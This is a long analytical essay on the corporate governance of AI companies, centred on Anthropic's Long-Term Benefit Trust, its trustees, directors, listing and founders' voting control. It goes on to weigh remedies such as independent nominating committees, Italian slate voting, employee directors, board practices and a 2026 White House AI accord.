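| Trustee | Joined | Main position | Left | Reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | | |
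| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a research organisation | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder, Alignment Research Center | April 2024 | Joined the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | January 2026 | Term ended |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | January 2026 | Term ended |
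| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court judge | August 2026 | Became an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | | |
| Chris Stubbs | October 2026 | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | | |

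Shah is the only trustee left from the group the company chose. The trustees must still consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* also describes trustees as choosing new members in consultation with Anthropic. The trustees don't have to follow the company's advice, but the chief executive's private doubts might end a candidacy, as they can at an ordinary company.

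Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as a form of accountability, since the other trustees must regularly decide whether each one should continue. But short terms, like fixed terms on a nonprofit board, could also make it easier to drop a trustee who has annoyed management.

The Trust has not had all five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. Each of the four directors it has elected joined the board when it had only three trustees. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen each of those directors. A group that small can probably agree quickly, but each trustee's ties and habits matter more than they would in a larger group.

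### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and was one of its three trustees when it won its majority on the board in April. When he joined, he was planning to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July for posts at Stanford University. Instead, after about seven months of helping to choose the people who oversee Anthropic's managers, he joined management in August as the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

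Cuéllar's move from the Trust to a job at Anthropic shows a gap in the Trust's protection against financial interests. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and draw no salary from it, but a trustee who would like to work there later has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Directors who hope for seats on other boards have a similar conflict, though for the trustee a single company controls the reward. No public evidence suggests that Cuéllar discussed the job while he was making decisions as a trustee, and his experience in law and international affairs suits it.

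### The directors

The table covers directors who have served since 2023. Its last column shows who elected them under the rules in force before Anthropic listed on the stock market.

| Director | Joined | Background | Left | Elected by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | By 2023 | Co-founder and chief executive | | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | By 2023 | Co-founder and president | | Common shareholders |
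| Luke Muehlhauser | By 2023 | Worked at Open Philanthropy | May 2024, to concentrate on that work | Not known |
| Yasmin Razavi | 2023 | General partner, Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | | Preferred shareholders |
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive, Confluent, a data company | May 2026, possibly over a conflict of interest | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder and chairman, Netflix | | The Trust |
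| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former White House official under Donald Trump | | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Chief executive, Novartis, a drug company | | The Trust |

The conflict of interest is only loops' guess about why Kreps resigned. His departure came about two years after he joined.

When Narasimhan joined the board on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) noted that the company had publicly credited the Trust with only three of them. The certificate of incorporation, which loops examined in October, gave common shareholders two seats, investors with voting preferred shares one, and the Trust four. The Amodeis held the common shareholders' seats and Razavi almost certainly held the investors' seat, so Liddell must have been the Trust's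 fourth director.

Coles and colleagues count directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. By that measure, 67% of Anthropic's sitting directors are co-opted, because everyone except the Amodeis joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive. That figure is hard to compare with those for ordinary companies, where the chief executive often helps choose new directors. At Anthropic, trustees elected three of the four co-opted directors, and the fourth represents an investor.

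The Trust has mostly elected people who have run large organisations. Hastings led Netflix for more than 25 years and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. Shah said the Trust chose him for his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines and vaccines, so he knows what it takes to show a regulator that a product is safe. His appointment also fitted Anthropic's business plans, since the company had launched products for life sciences and healthcare in the previous six months.

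Hastings said when he joined that he believed in Anthropic's approach to developing AI. New directors usually praise the company, so this is weak evidence of how he would vote. His statement contrasts with Christiano's doubts about the whole industry when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. No director the Trust has elected so far has made a career in AI safety.

### Three votes out of six

The Trust's directors held a majority for only a few weeks. After Kreps resigned in May, they had three of the six filled seats, although the Trust kept its right to elect four of seven. Under the certificate that loops examined, the chief executive can break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote.

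Suppose all four of the Trust's seats are filled and the other three directors always support Dario Amodei. The Trust's directors can then dismiss him, or reject any proposal he makes, by four votes to three. If one of the Trust's seats is empty, a vote to dismiss him could tie at three to three. The motion would then fail for lack of a majority, even if the conflict-of-interest rule stopped him from breaking the tie.

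If management proposed a large deal and the board split the same way, Dario Amodei could use his tie-break to approve a proposal that would otherwise fail. The vacancy therefore leaves the Trust's three directors unable to dismiss him or block his proposals without support from Razavi or Daniela Amodei.

This example treats the directors as two fixed groups, but they may not be. Razavi represents investors and might want to replace a chief executive who was losing money. One of the Trust's directors might also support management when the others did not, so even a full set of four would not guarantee a majority against management.

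The seat was still empty on 7 October 2026, according to loops. Reports of the company's listing in November named no successor to Kreps, so the vacancy had probably lasted about six months by then. The trustees could fill the seat, but they may have wanted time to find a good candidate for a company about to sell shares to the public. They appointed Bernanke and Stubbs to two of their own seats in the same period. Loops, who calls for more openness about Anthropic's governance, urged them to fill the board seat as well.

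Other rules can limit what a majority can do. An earlier version of the certificate required either 61% of the directors or the investors' representative to approve certain decisions listed in an unpublished agreement. On a seven-member board, 61% means five directors, so the Trust's four could not have approved those decisions alone. Loops reports that the certificate no longer contains this rule, but that investors probably keep some powers under another private agreement. Loops also predicted that Anthropic would amend the certificate again for the share offering, so the chief executive's tie-break may have changed since.

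### The share offering and the founders' vote

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 prospectus on 1 June 2026. It published the document on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion and another $26 billion of shares privately. An offering formally closes when buyers receive their shares, usually within a few days.

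The listing gave the founders new control through a company called Founder LLC. It holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't elect, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven founders are Founder LLC's only members at first, and each has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of them can therefore decide the result, even if every other shareholder disagrees.

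Anthropic's arrangement spreads power more widely than those of Meta and SpaceX, where one founder holds a majority. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and he needs three other founders to agree with him. In theory, the other founders could vote him off the board, though he would remain chief executive unless the directors dismissed him. But the seven founders, who include his sister, have worked closely together for years.

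Power within Founder LLC may become more concentrated as people leave, because only continuing founders vote. If two of the seven left, three votes would be a majority, and the Amodeis would need only one other founder to vote with them.

Before the listing, investors had their own seat on the board. The founders now have enough votes to fill all three seats that the Trust doesn't control, so the trustees and four founders can together choose the whole board without public shareholders' support. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders could differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

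Anthropic defends the founders' vote by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. The arrangement also protects the company from shareholders who might press it to release a model too soon. However, the founders have a large financial interest of their own, since each held or had rights to more than 240 million shares in September, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their financial motive but still leaves them with far more at stake than the trustees.

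### The board's committees

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the Trust can elect most of its directors. The resulting exemption usually benefits companies with a powerful founder or parent. Anthropic qualifies because of a trust it created to be independent of its management, and it uses the exemption to put a manager on the committee that proposes directors.

That manager is Daniela Amodei, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive. Apart from the nominating committee, Anthropic follows the usual rules. Most of its directors count as independent, as do all members of its audit and compensation committees.

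Her place on the nominating committee may matter less than it would at an ordinary company, because the committee can only recommend people. The trustees elect their own directors, and the founders' vote decides who fills the remaining seats. But recommendations affect which candidates receive serious attention, and directors also advise the trustees on choosing new trustees. She can therefore influence appointments as a committee member, a director and one of the seven founders. Shivdasani and Yermack's finding about chief executives on nominating committees doesn't apply directly to her, because she is not the chief executive, but she has a similar reason to prefer directors who won't challenge him.

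When Anthropic published its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee had two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two, Kolter and Christiano. Narasimhan and Liddell can still ask whether staff have followed the company's rules and whether anyone checked a claim independently, but they will probably depend on staff or outside advisers for technical questions.

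KSL's account of the filing names the committee's members but doesn't mention any power to hold back a model, which OpenAI's committee has in writing. If Anthropic's committee lacks that power, the company's safety directors would have to persuade the full board to stop a release, and the chief executive might break a tied vote.

### How others can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic created the Trust, it described the structure as an experiment that might need correcting. Morley and colleagues list three ways to make important changes to the Trust's powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the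 Trust gained power.

From the start, critics worried about shareholders' ability to act without the trustees, because trustees may hesitate to anger investors who can weaken the Trust. The critics couldn't judge how serious the danger was, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. Loops found no procedure in the pre-listing certificate for shareholders to override the Trust and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. Converting Class T shares into ordinary ones required the Trust's consent.

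The listing changed who might overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders and employees can overrule it together. Under the S-1, employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and can vote only on certain matters.

If the Trust filled its empty seat and its four directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not remove those directors themselves, because only the trustees can. The founders could instead ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. Employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and could also vote.

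Giving employees this role could protect the company from trustees who made a serious mistake, because staff are well placed to know whether an accusation is true. Employees might also refuse to help the founders. But many employees own shares whose value could fall if the company lost its chief executive or held back a model, and OpenAI's employees had a similar incentive.

According to the prospectus, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists. Staggered terms would slow a hostile takeover but also protect weak directors from shareholders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. If someone who did not share Anthropic's mission came to hold the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit purpose.

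### Is the Trust strong enough?

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports that view. Christiano, the trustee whose work was most clearly about AI safety, left in 2024. The four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, an economist and an astrophysicist. Yet the S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are supposed to have.

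Stubbs comes closest to filling the gap. He advises the US government on technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists, and has written about whether other researchers can reproduce work done with AI. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". He was on one of the teams that found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, contrary to what most astronomers expected. This is some evidence of independent thinking, although challenging a scientific theory is different from challenging a chief executive.

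There is a reasonable case for choosing such people. Trustees choose directors and don't test models, so experience of judging leaders may be more useful to them than technical knowledge. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Anthropic (2026) stressed his understanding of how economies respond to disruption. Well-known trustees with established careers may also find it easier to resist pressure. But trustees who can't assess safety evidence need directors who can, and the directors they have elected are not specialists either. Both groups could therefore depend on the managers' account of the risks.

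Morley and colleagues, who helped to design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, defend it as a balance between independence and accountability. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, but they must consult it, face re-election every year and can be sued. Anthropic can ask a court to make them follow the trust agreement, and so can shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues call the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment". They had an interest in presenting it well, but they also described the limits on the trustees' power.

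Their concern about unaccountable trustees has some basis. Fortune (2026) interviewed the law professor Jesse Fried about Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent board could act against the wishes of its parent company, Unilever. During a dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried complained that the board's members could do what they wanted and that Unilever could not easily remove them. A trust that nobody could overrule might do similar damage at a far larger company. But the more easily founders and staff can overrule the trustees, the less the trustees can protect the public from mistakes the founders and staff make.

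According to TIME, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and customers during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The Trust had not yet elected a director then. His answer is less certain now, because the Trust's directors will have enough votes to dismiss the chief executive if it fills its fourth seat. An Anthropic board that dismissed Amodei would face some of the same problems that OpenAI's board faced.

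Neither the Trust nor any of its directors is publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management, even over contested decisions such as the company's stock market listing. The day before the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called it reckless and expressed concern about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). The trustees may agree with the company's strategy, may have changed parts of it in private, or may have been reluctant to object.

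Now that Anthropic is listed, it must report when a director leaves over a disagreement, which may make some future disagreements easier to see. The rule did not cover Kreps's resignation in May, and it doesn't apply to trustees, who can still leave at the end of a one-year term without a public explanation.

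## Ways to choose directors who will object

A board can have the votes to stop its chief executive and never use them, so reformers have looked for ways to make directors more likely to object. Some would change who nominates directors or give outsiders a few seats. Others would change how the board works, or rely on promises and laws that bind the whole company. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and the best-tested one doesn't apply to the leading AI companies.

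### Keeping the chief executive out of nominations

In 2003, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, stock exchanges issued rules that required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to leave nominations, executive pay and auditing to independent directors. Many companies already met these requirements, so researchers could compare those companies with the ones that had to change.

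Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, used data on 1,231 listed companies from 1996 to 2009 to test whether companies that had to change to comply with the rules became more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. For each rule, they matched companies that did not comply at the end of 2001 with similar companies in the same industry that did.

Let S be the increase in the probability of a forced dismissal when a company's performance falls from the 75th percentile of the sample to the 25th. The estimated effect of a rule is then

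(change in S at companies that had to change) − (change in S at companies that already complied).

The subtraction removes anything that affected all companies, such as the closer public scrutiny that followed the scandals.

Before the rules, S was 1.7 percentage points at companies without a fully independent nominating committee. It then rose by 2 points more there than at companies that already had one. When performance is measured by operating profit instead of share returns, S started at 0.65 points and the extra rise was 2.1 points. Dismissals were still rare, but they depended much more on performance.

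Making the nominating committee independent affected dismissals even where the board already had an independent majority, and the effect was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Making the audit and pay committees independent had no significant effect on dismissals. These results suggest that control over nominations itself mattered.

Guo and Masulis offer two explanations. Sitting directors depend less on the chief executive's goodwill to be nominated again, and the chief executive has fewer chances to bring in friends who meet the legal definition of independence. If the first explanation is right, the rule could make a board more willing to object even before any new directors join.

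Like other research on dismissals, the study can't distinguish failing chief executives from unlucky ones, or show whether these boards became better at judging risks to the public. But it is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of strict and lenient boards, because the exchanges, not the companies, decided that the committees had to change.

The rule on nominations does not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, because OpenAI is not listed and controlled companies are exempt. But without waiting for a new law, Anthropic could give Daniela Amodei's place on its nominating committee to a director whom the Trust elected. The OpenAI Foundation could at least disclose who proposed each new director.

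### Seats for minority shareholders

An independent committee can do little if a controlling shareholder can vote out its members. Italy deals with this by reserving board seats for other investors through slate voting, which Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016) describe in *Dissenting Directors*. Shareholders who together hold a minimum stake, generally between 1% and 2%, can propose a ranked list of candidates. The list with the most votes fills most of the board, but at least one seat goes to the list that comes second.

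Suppose that two lists of candidates compete for a nine-member board, one from a shareholder with 45% of the shares and the other from a group of investment funds that together hold 16%. The shareholder's list wins 53% of the votes cast and the funds' list wins 20%. The funds get at least one director, and the largest shareholder cannot prevent this. The law disregards a second list if its backers are linked to the first list's backers, because a controlling shareholder could otherwise use a second list to take that seat as well.

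Italy's association of institutional investors coordinates most of the minority lists. Its nominees must be independent of the investors who chose them and must promise not to take an executive job at the company while they are directors. Anthropic's Trust could adopt a similar promise, but the promise would also need a waiting period to cover a case like Cuéllar's, in which a trustee left to become an executive.

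In 2021, 56.1% of Italian listed companies had at least one director appointed by minority shareholders, according to Diligent's *Italian activists face unique battle for board seats*. It is harder to find out what those directors do. Marchetti and colleagues searched company filings and the press for open disagreements involving independent directors between 2003 and early 2016. They found 37 at 26 companies, about a tenth of listed companies. These included 26 resignations, 23 votes against a decision and five abstentions.

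Italian companies don't routinely disclose how each director voted, so there were probably many more disagreements that never became public. The total also includes independent directors elected by the majority, so it doesn't show that reserved seats made dissent more common. Nearly half of these directors objected by leaving, which may have warned investors but also removed critics from the board.

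Italian law gives directors a reason to stay and object. A director who was not negligent can avoid liability for a harmful decision by promptly recording a dissent in the minutes and informing the chair of the company's statutory auditors, a separate supervisory body. Resigning does not give the same protection. Delaware law gives directors less reason to dissent.

Slate voting is meant to protect minority shareholders, but it can also let one of them take control of the board. At companies with no majority owner, an investor can put forward a long list of candidates and win most of the seats. The activist fund Elliott did this at Telecom Italia in 2018 with a 9% stake, according to ECGI's *Italian slate voting and semi-dispersed corporate ownership*. Its list got 33.47% of the votes, compared with 31.68% for the rival list.

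Sitting directors can use lists too. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Outgoing Board's Slate* (2026) explains that a 2024 law expressly allows an outgoing board to propose its own list, subject to conditions. The bank Monte dei Paschi was the first company to use the new rules. Its board backed a rival to the chief executive, Luigi Lovaglio, who wanted another term, according to Gulf Today's *Italy overhauls its corporate and financial laws* (2026). A board that can nominate its successors may therefore be able to resist a chief executive as well as protect one.

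American companies can get a similar result through cumulative voting. Each share carries one vote for every open seat, and shareholders can give all their votes to a single candidate. To be sure of electing k directors out of N, a group needs more than

k / (N + 1)

of the votes. With twelve seats, as at Meta, one director would take just under 8%. Zuckerberg's holding companies had about 56% of Meta's votes in October 2026, so if all the other shareholders agreed on their candidates, they could elect five of the twelve directors.

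Delaware allows cumulative voting only if a company's charter provides for it, and a controlling shareholder is unlikely to add that provision. Minority investors might also choose directors who want faster releases and higher profits. The reserved seat makes a director less dependent on the chief executive, which should make objecting easier, but it doesn't determine what the director will object to.

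### Directors elected by employees

Employees often know about problems before directors do. In many German companies, employees elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded shortly before and shortly after Germany changed this requirement in August 1994. Stock corporations that already existed then had to reserve a third of their board seats for employees, while smaller ones founded afterwards did not.

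In the study, companies with employee directors built up more capital, such as buildings and machinery, than similar companies. Economists had often predicted the opposite, because they expected investors to put less money into a company if workers could use their power to demand a larger share of the returns. Companies with employee directors also paid no higher wages than similar companies and outsourced less of their work. There was no clear effect on profitability.

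These results weaken the argument that outsiders on a board paralyse a company. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because a company can invest more even if its directors never challenge a manager. Most of the companies were also much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic and made ordinary products.

At an AI company, the main benefit of having an employee on the board would probably be information. An employee director at OpenAI might have heard from colleagues about the warning signs before the Hugging Face incident, but only if those colleagues had recognised the signs' importance.

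Employees who elect a director may not want one who opposes the chief executive. A director elected by OpenAI's staff in 2023 would probably have voted to keep Altman. Giving the vote only to safety staff would reduce this problem, but their managers might then try to influence who joined those teams. A secret ballot and protection against dismissal would be important either way, because an employee director works for the person the board is supposed to judge.

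### Changing how the board works

Boards can make it easier to object without replacing anyone. Karnofsky recommends several practices that he has seen help.

One is the closed session, in which directors talk without the chief executive or other employees. He thinks the chair should schedule one at every meeting. If the chair instead asks whether anyone wants a closed session, a director who says yes has already implied that something is wrong. The 2003 exchange rules required listed companies to hold regular meetings without management, but OpenAI's boards can choose whether to hold them.

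Karnofsky also suggests that one director act as a staff liaison who talks to employees often, offers them confidentiality and tries to earn their trust. The liaison can hold office hours and go to company events to help with this. He has often seen directors who knew too little to get involved, and employees who knew a great deal but found the directors intimidating. A liaison gives the board a source of information that the chief executive does not control. But if the liaison tends to avoid conflict, staff may report a problem and wrongly assume that the rest of the board will hear of it.

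Regular reviews of the chief executive serve a related purpose. Karnofsky has most often seen one director interview the people who report to the chief executive and combine their views with evidence of the organisation's progress. He says that staff often hold back even when promised anonymity, and that the director may lack important information. A yearly review would still have given OpenAI's old board an ordinary reason to interview Murati and other executives separately, instead of collecting evidence in secret.

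He would limit a board to about ten people and have directors ask whether each candidate is one of the ten best people in the world for it, rather than whether the candidate seems fine. This would make it harder to add someone merely because nobody objects. But a higher standard could favour famous people, so the board needs to say what the candidate should be best at.

He tests candidates more directly in his own interviews, asking when a board should defer to the chief executive, how it can tell whether the chief executive is doing well, and what should make it consider a replacement. Most have no worked-out answer and ask him what he thinks. Because candidates can easily prepare a good answer, a board could learn more by asking for an occasion when the candidate opposed a colleague they liked, and then calling that colleague.

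Some decisions matter more because they can weaken every later board. Karnofsky thinks directors should not defer to the chief executive on agreements that give an outsider a veto, on transfers of major assets, or on who joins the board. Directors who object after signing an agreement like MPower's may no longer have the power to act.

All this takes time, and Karnofsky does not think every organisation should do it. He asks what would happen if the board paid no attention. At a charity with three employees, the worst result might be a badly spent budget. An AI company that could harm people around the world has much more reason to spend time on its board.

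### Real and assigned dissent

A board that rarely argues could ask one director to play devil's advocate on a proposal, at almost no cost. The job could rotate so that nobody became known as the troublemaker.

Experiments suggest that asking someone to play devil's advocate is a poor substitute for having someone who actually disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people who heard a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who heard any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In another experiment published that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

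People can easily dismiss an argument when they know the speaker doesn't have to believe it. The group may also become more confident because it feels it has considered the other side. At an AI company, directors might listen politely to someone assigned to argue against releasing a model, then approve the release and record in the minutes that they had debated it.

Participants in these short laboratory exercises did not have to decide whether to dismiss a longtime colleague. Sincere dissenters on a real board may also face the social distancing that Westphal and Khanna described. The experiments may therefore overstate how much a board would gain from one dissenter. They still suggest that a board should recruit people who hold different views, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Christiano, before relying on assigned roles.

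### Voluntary promises and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement about advanced AI models. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

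The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator. It should also have an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

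If directors heard from the staff who run the safety controls and from an auditor, they would not have to rely on the chief executive's summary. On paper, this would improve the board's information more than anything else. It would also make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody had told them.

But the accord doesn't define what makes a committee independent. If companies use the exchanges' definition, SpaceX, which owns xAI, could fill its committee with old associates of Musk. The accord also doesn't state that the committee can stop a release, so it requires less of OpenAI than the company's existing commitments to two state attorneys general do.

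Companies can also choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees this as an advantage, because it avoids a rigid licensing system and lets methods change as models do. This is reasonable while few people know how to audit such models, but an auditor who depends on management for the next contract has a reason to be agreeable too. A board committee could reduce this problem by hiring the auditor itself, as the audit committees of listed companies do for their accounts.

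Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke its public promise, but notes that nobody has specified the penalties or what would happen to a new company that never signed. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says courts could eventually give the accord some weight, since voluntary commitments can influence what counts as reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign.

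The companies had not yet shown how their committees would work when they met officials on 3 December 2026. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said only that companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, 120 days after its creation in early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility that its terms will become law.

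California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to report dangers internally and anonymously. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person does not receive it.

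The California law does not affect who sits on a board or require directors to act on what they read. Quarterly reports may also come too late, since less than two months passed between the first internal warnings and the Hugging Face break-in. But the company must send the reports whether or not the chief executive wants to, and a director who ignored a written warning would find it harder to claim not to have known.

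### Deadlock, leaks and lost trust

Many experienced directors would object that a board full of critics can't run anything. Marchetti and colleagues regard dissent as vital, but they take this objection seriously. A dissenter may want publicity or have a private agenda, and repeated conflict can push directors into opposing camps and make them trust each other less.

Deadlock is most likely when a remedy adds directors who want different things, as in the model by Donaldson and colleagues. Reserving seats for investors or employees can add such directors. A single reserved seat on a nine-member board would decide a vote only if the other eight split evenly, but several such seats could leave no group with a majority. Independent nominating committees are less likely to cause deadlock, because they can choose people who share the organisation's purpose but are more willing to challenge the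 chief executive. Closed sessions and regular reviews add no votes, and they may help directors settle a disagreement before it becomes a crisis.

The risk of leaks also depends on whom directors feel they represent. A director elected by investors or employees owes the same duties to the company as any other, but may feel pressure to tell the people who elected them what happened. Informal loyalties can create the same problem, since Zilis seems to have kept Musk informed about OpenAI although she did not hold a reserved seat. Hiring an outside auditor gives more people access to sensitive information, although a contract can restrict what they disclose. Giving employees more ways to reach directors might reduce leaks, because they would have less reason to go to the press.

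Management's trust is harder to protect. A chief executive may resent a staff liaison who seems to be collecting complaints, and employees may use the liaison to get around decisions they dislike. The liaison should therefore listen to staff without giving them instructions. Putting reviews and closed sessions on a fixed schedule also helps, because the chief executive then has less reason to see them as an accusation.

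Some chief executives will still tell a stricter board less, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts, but staff and auditors can supply some of the missing information. In the earlier invented example, the randomly chosen board had about a 30% chance of removing a failing chief executive, because it learned of the failure only half the time. If a liaison and an auditor raised its chance of finding out to 80%, the chance of removal would rise to about 49%. The more agreeable board's chance of removing the chief executive would be at most 34%, even if it learned of every failure, because its members would still be reluctant to vote for removal.
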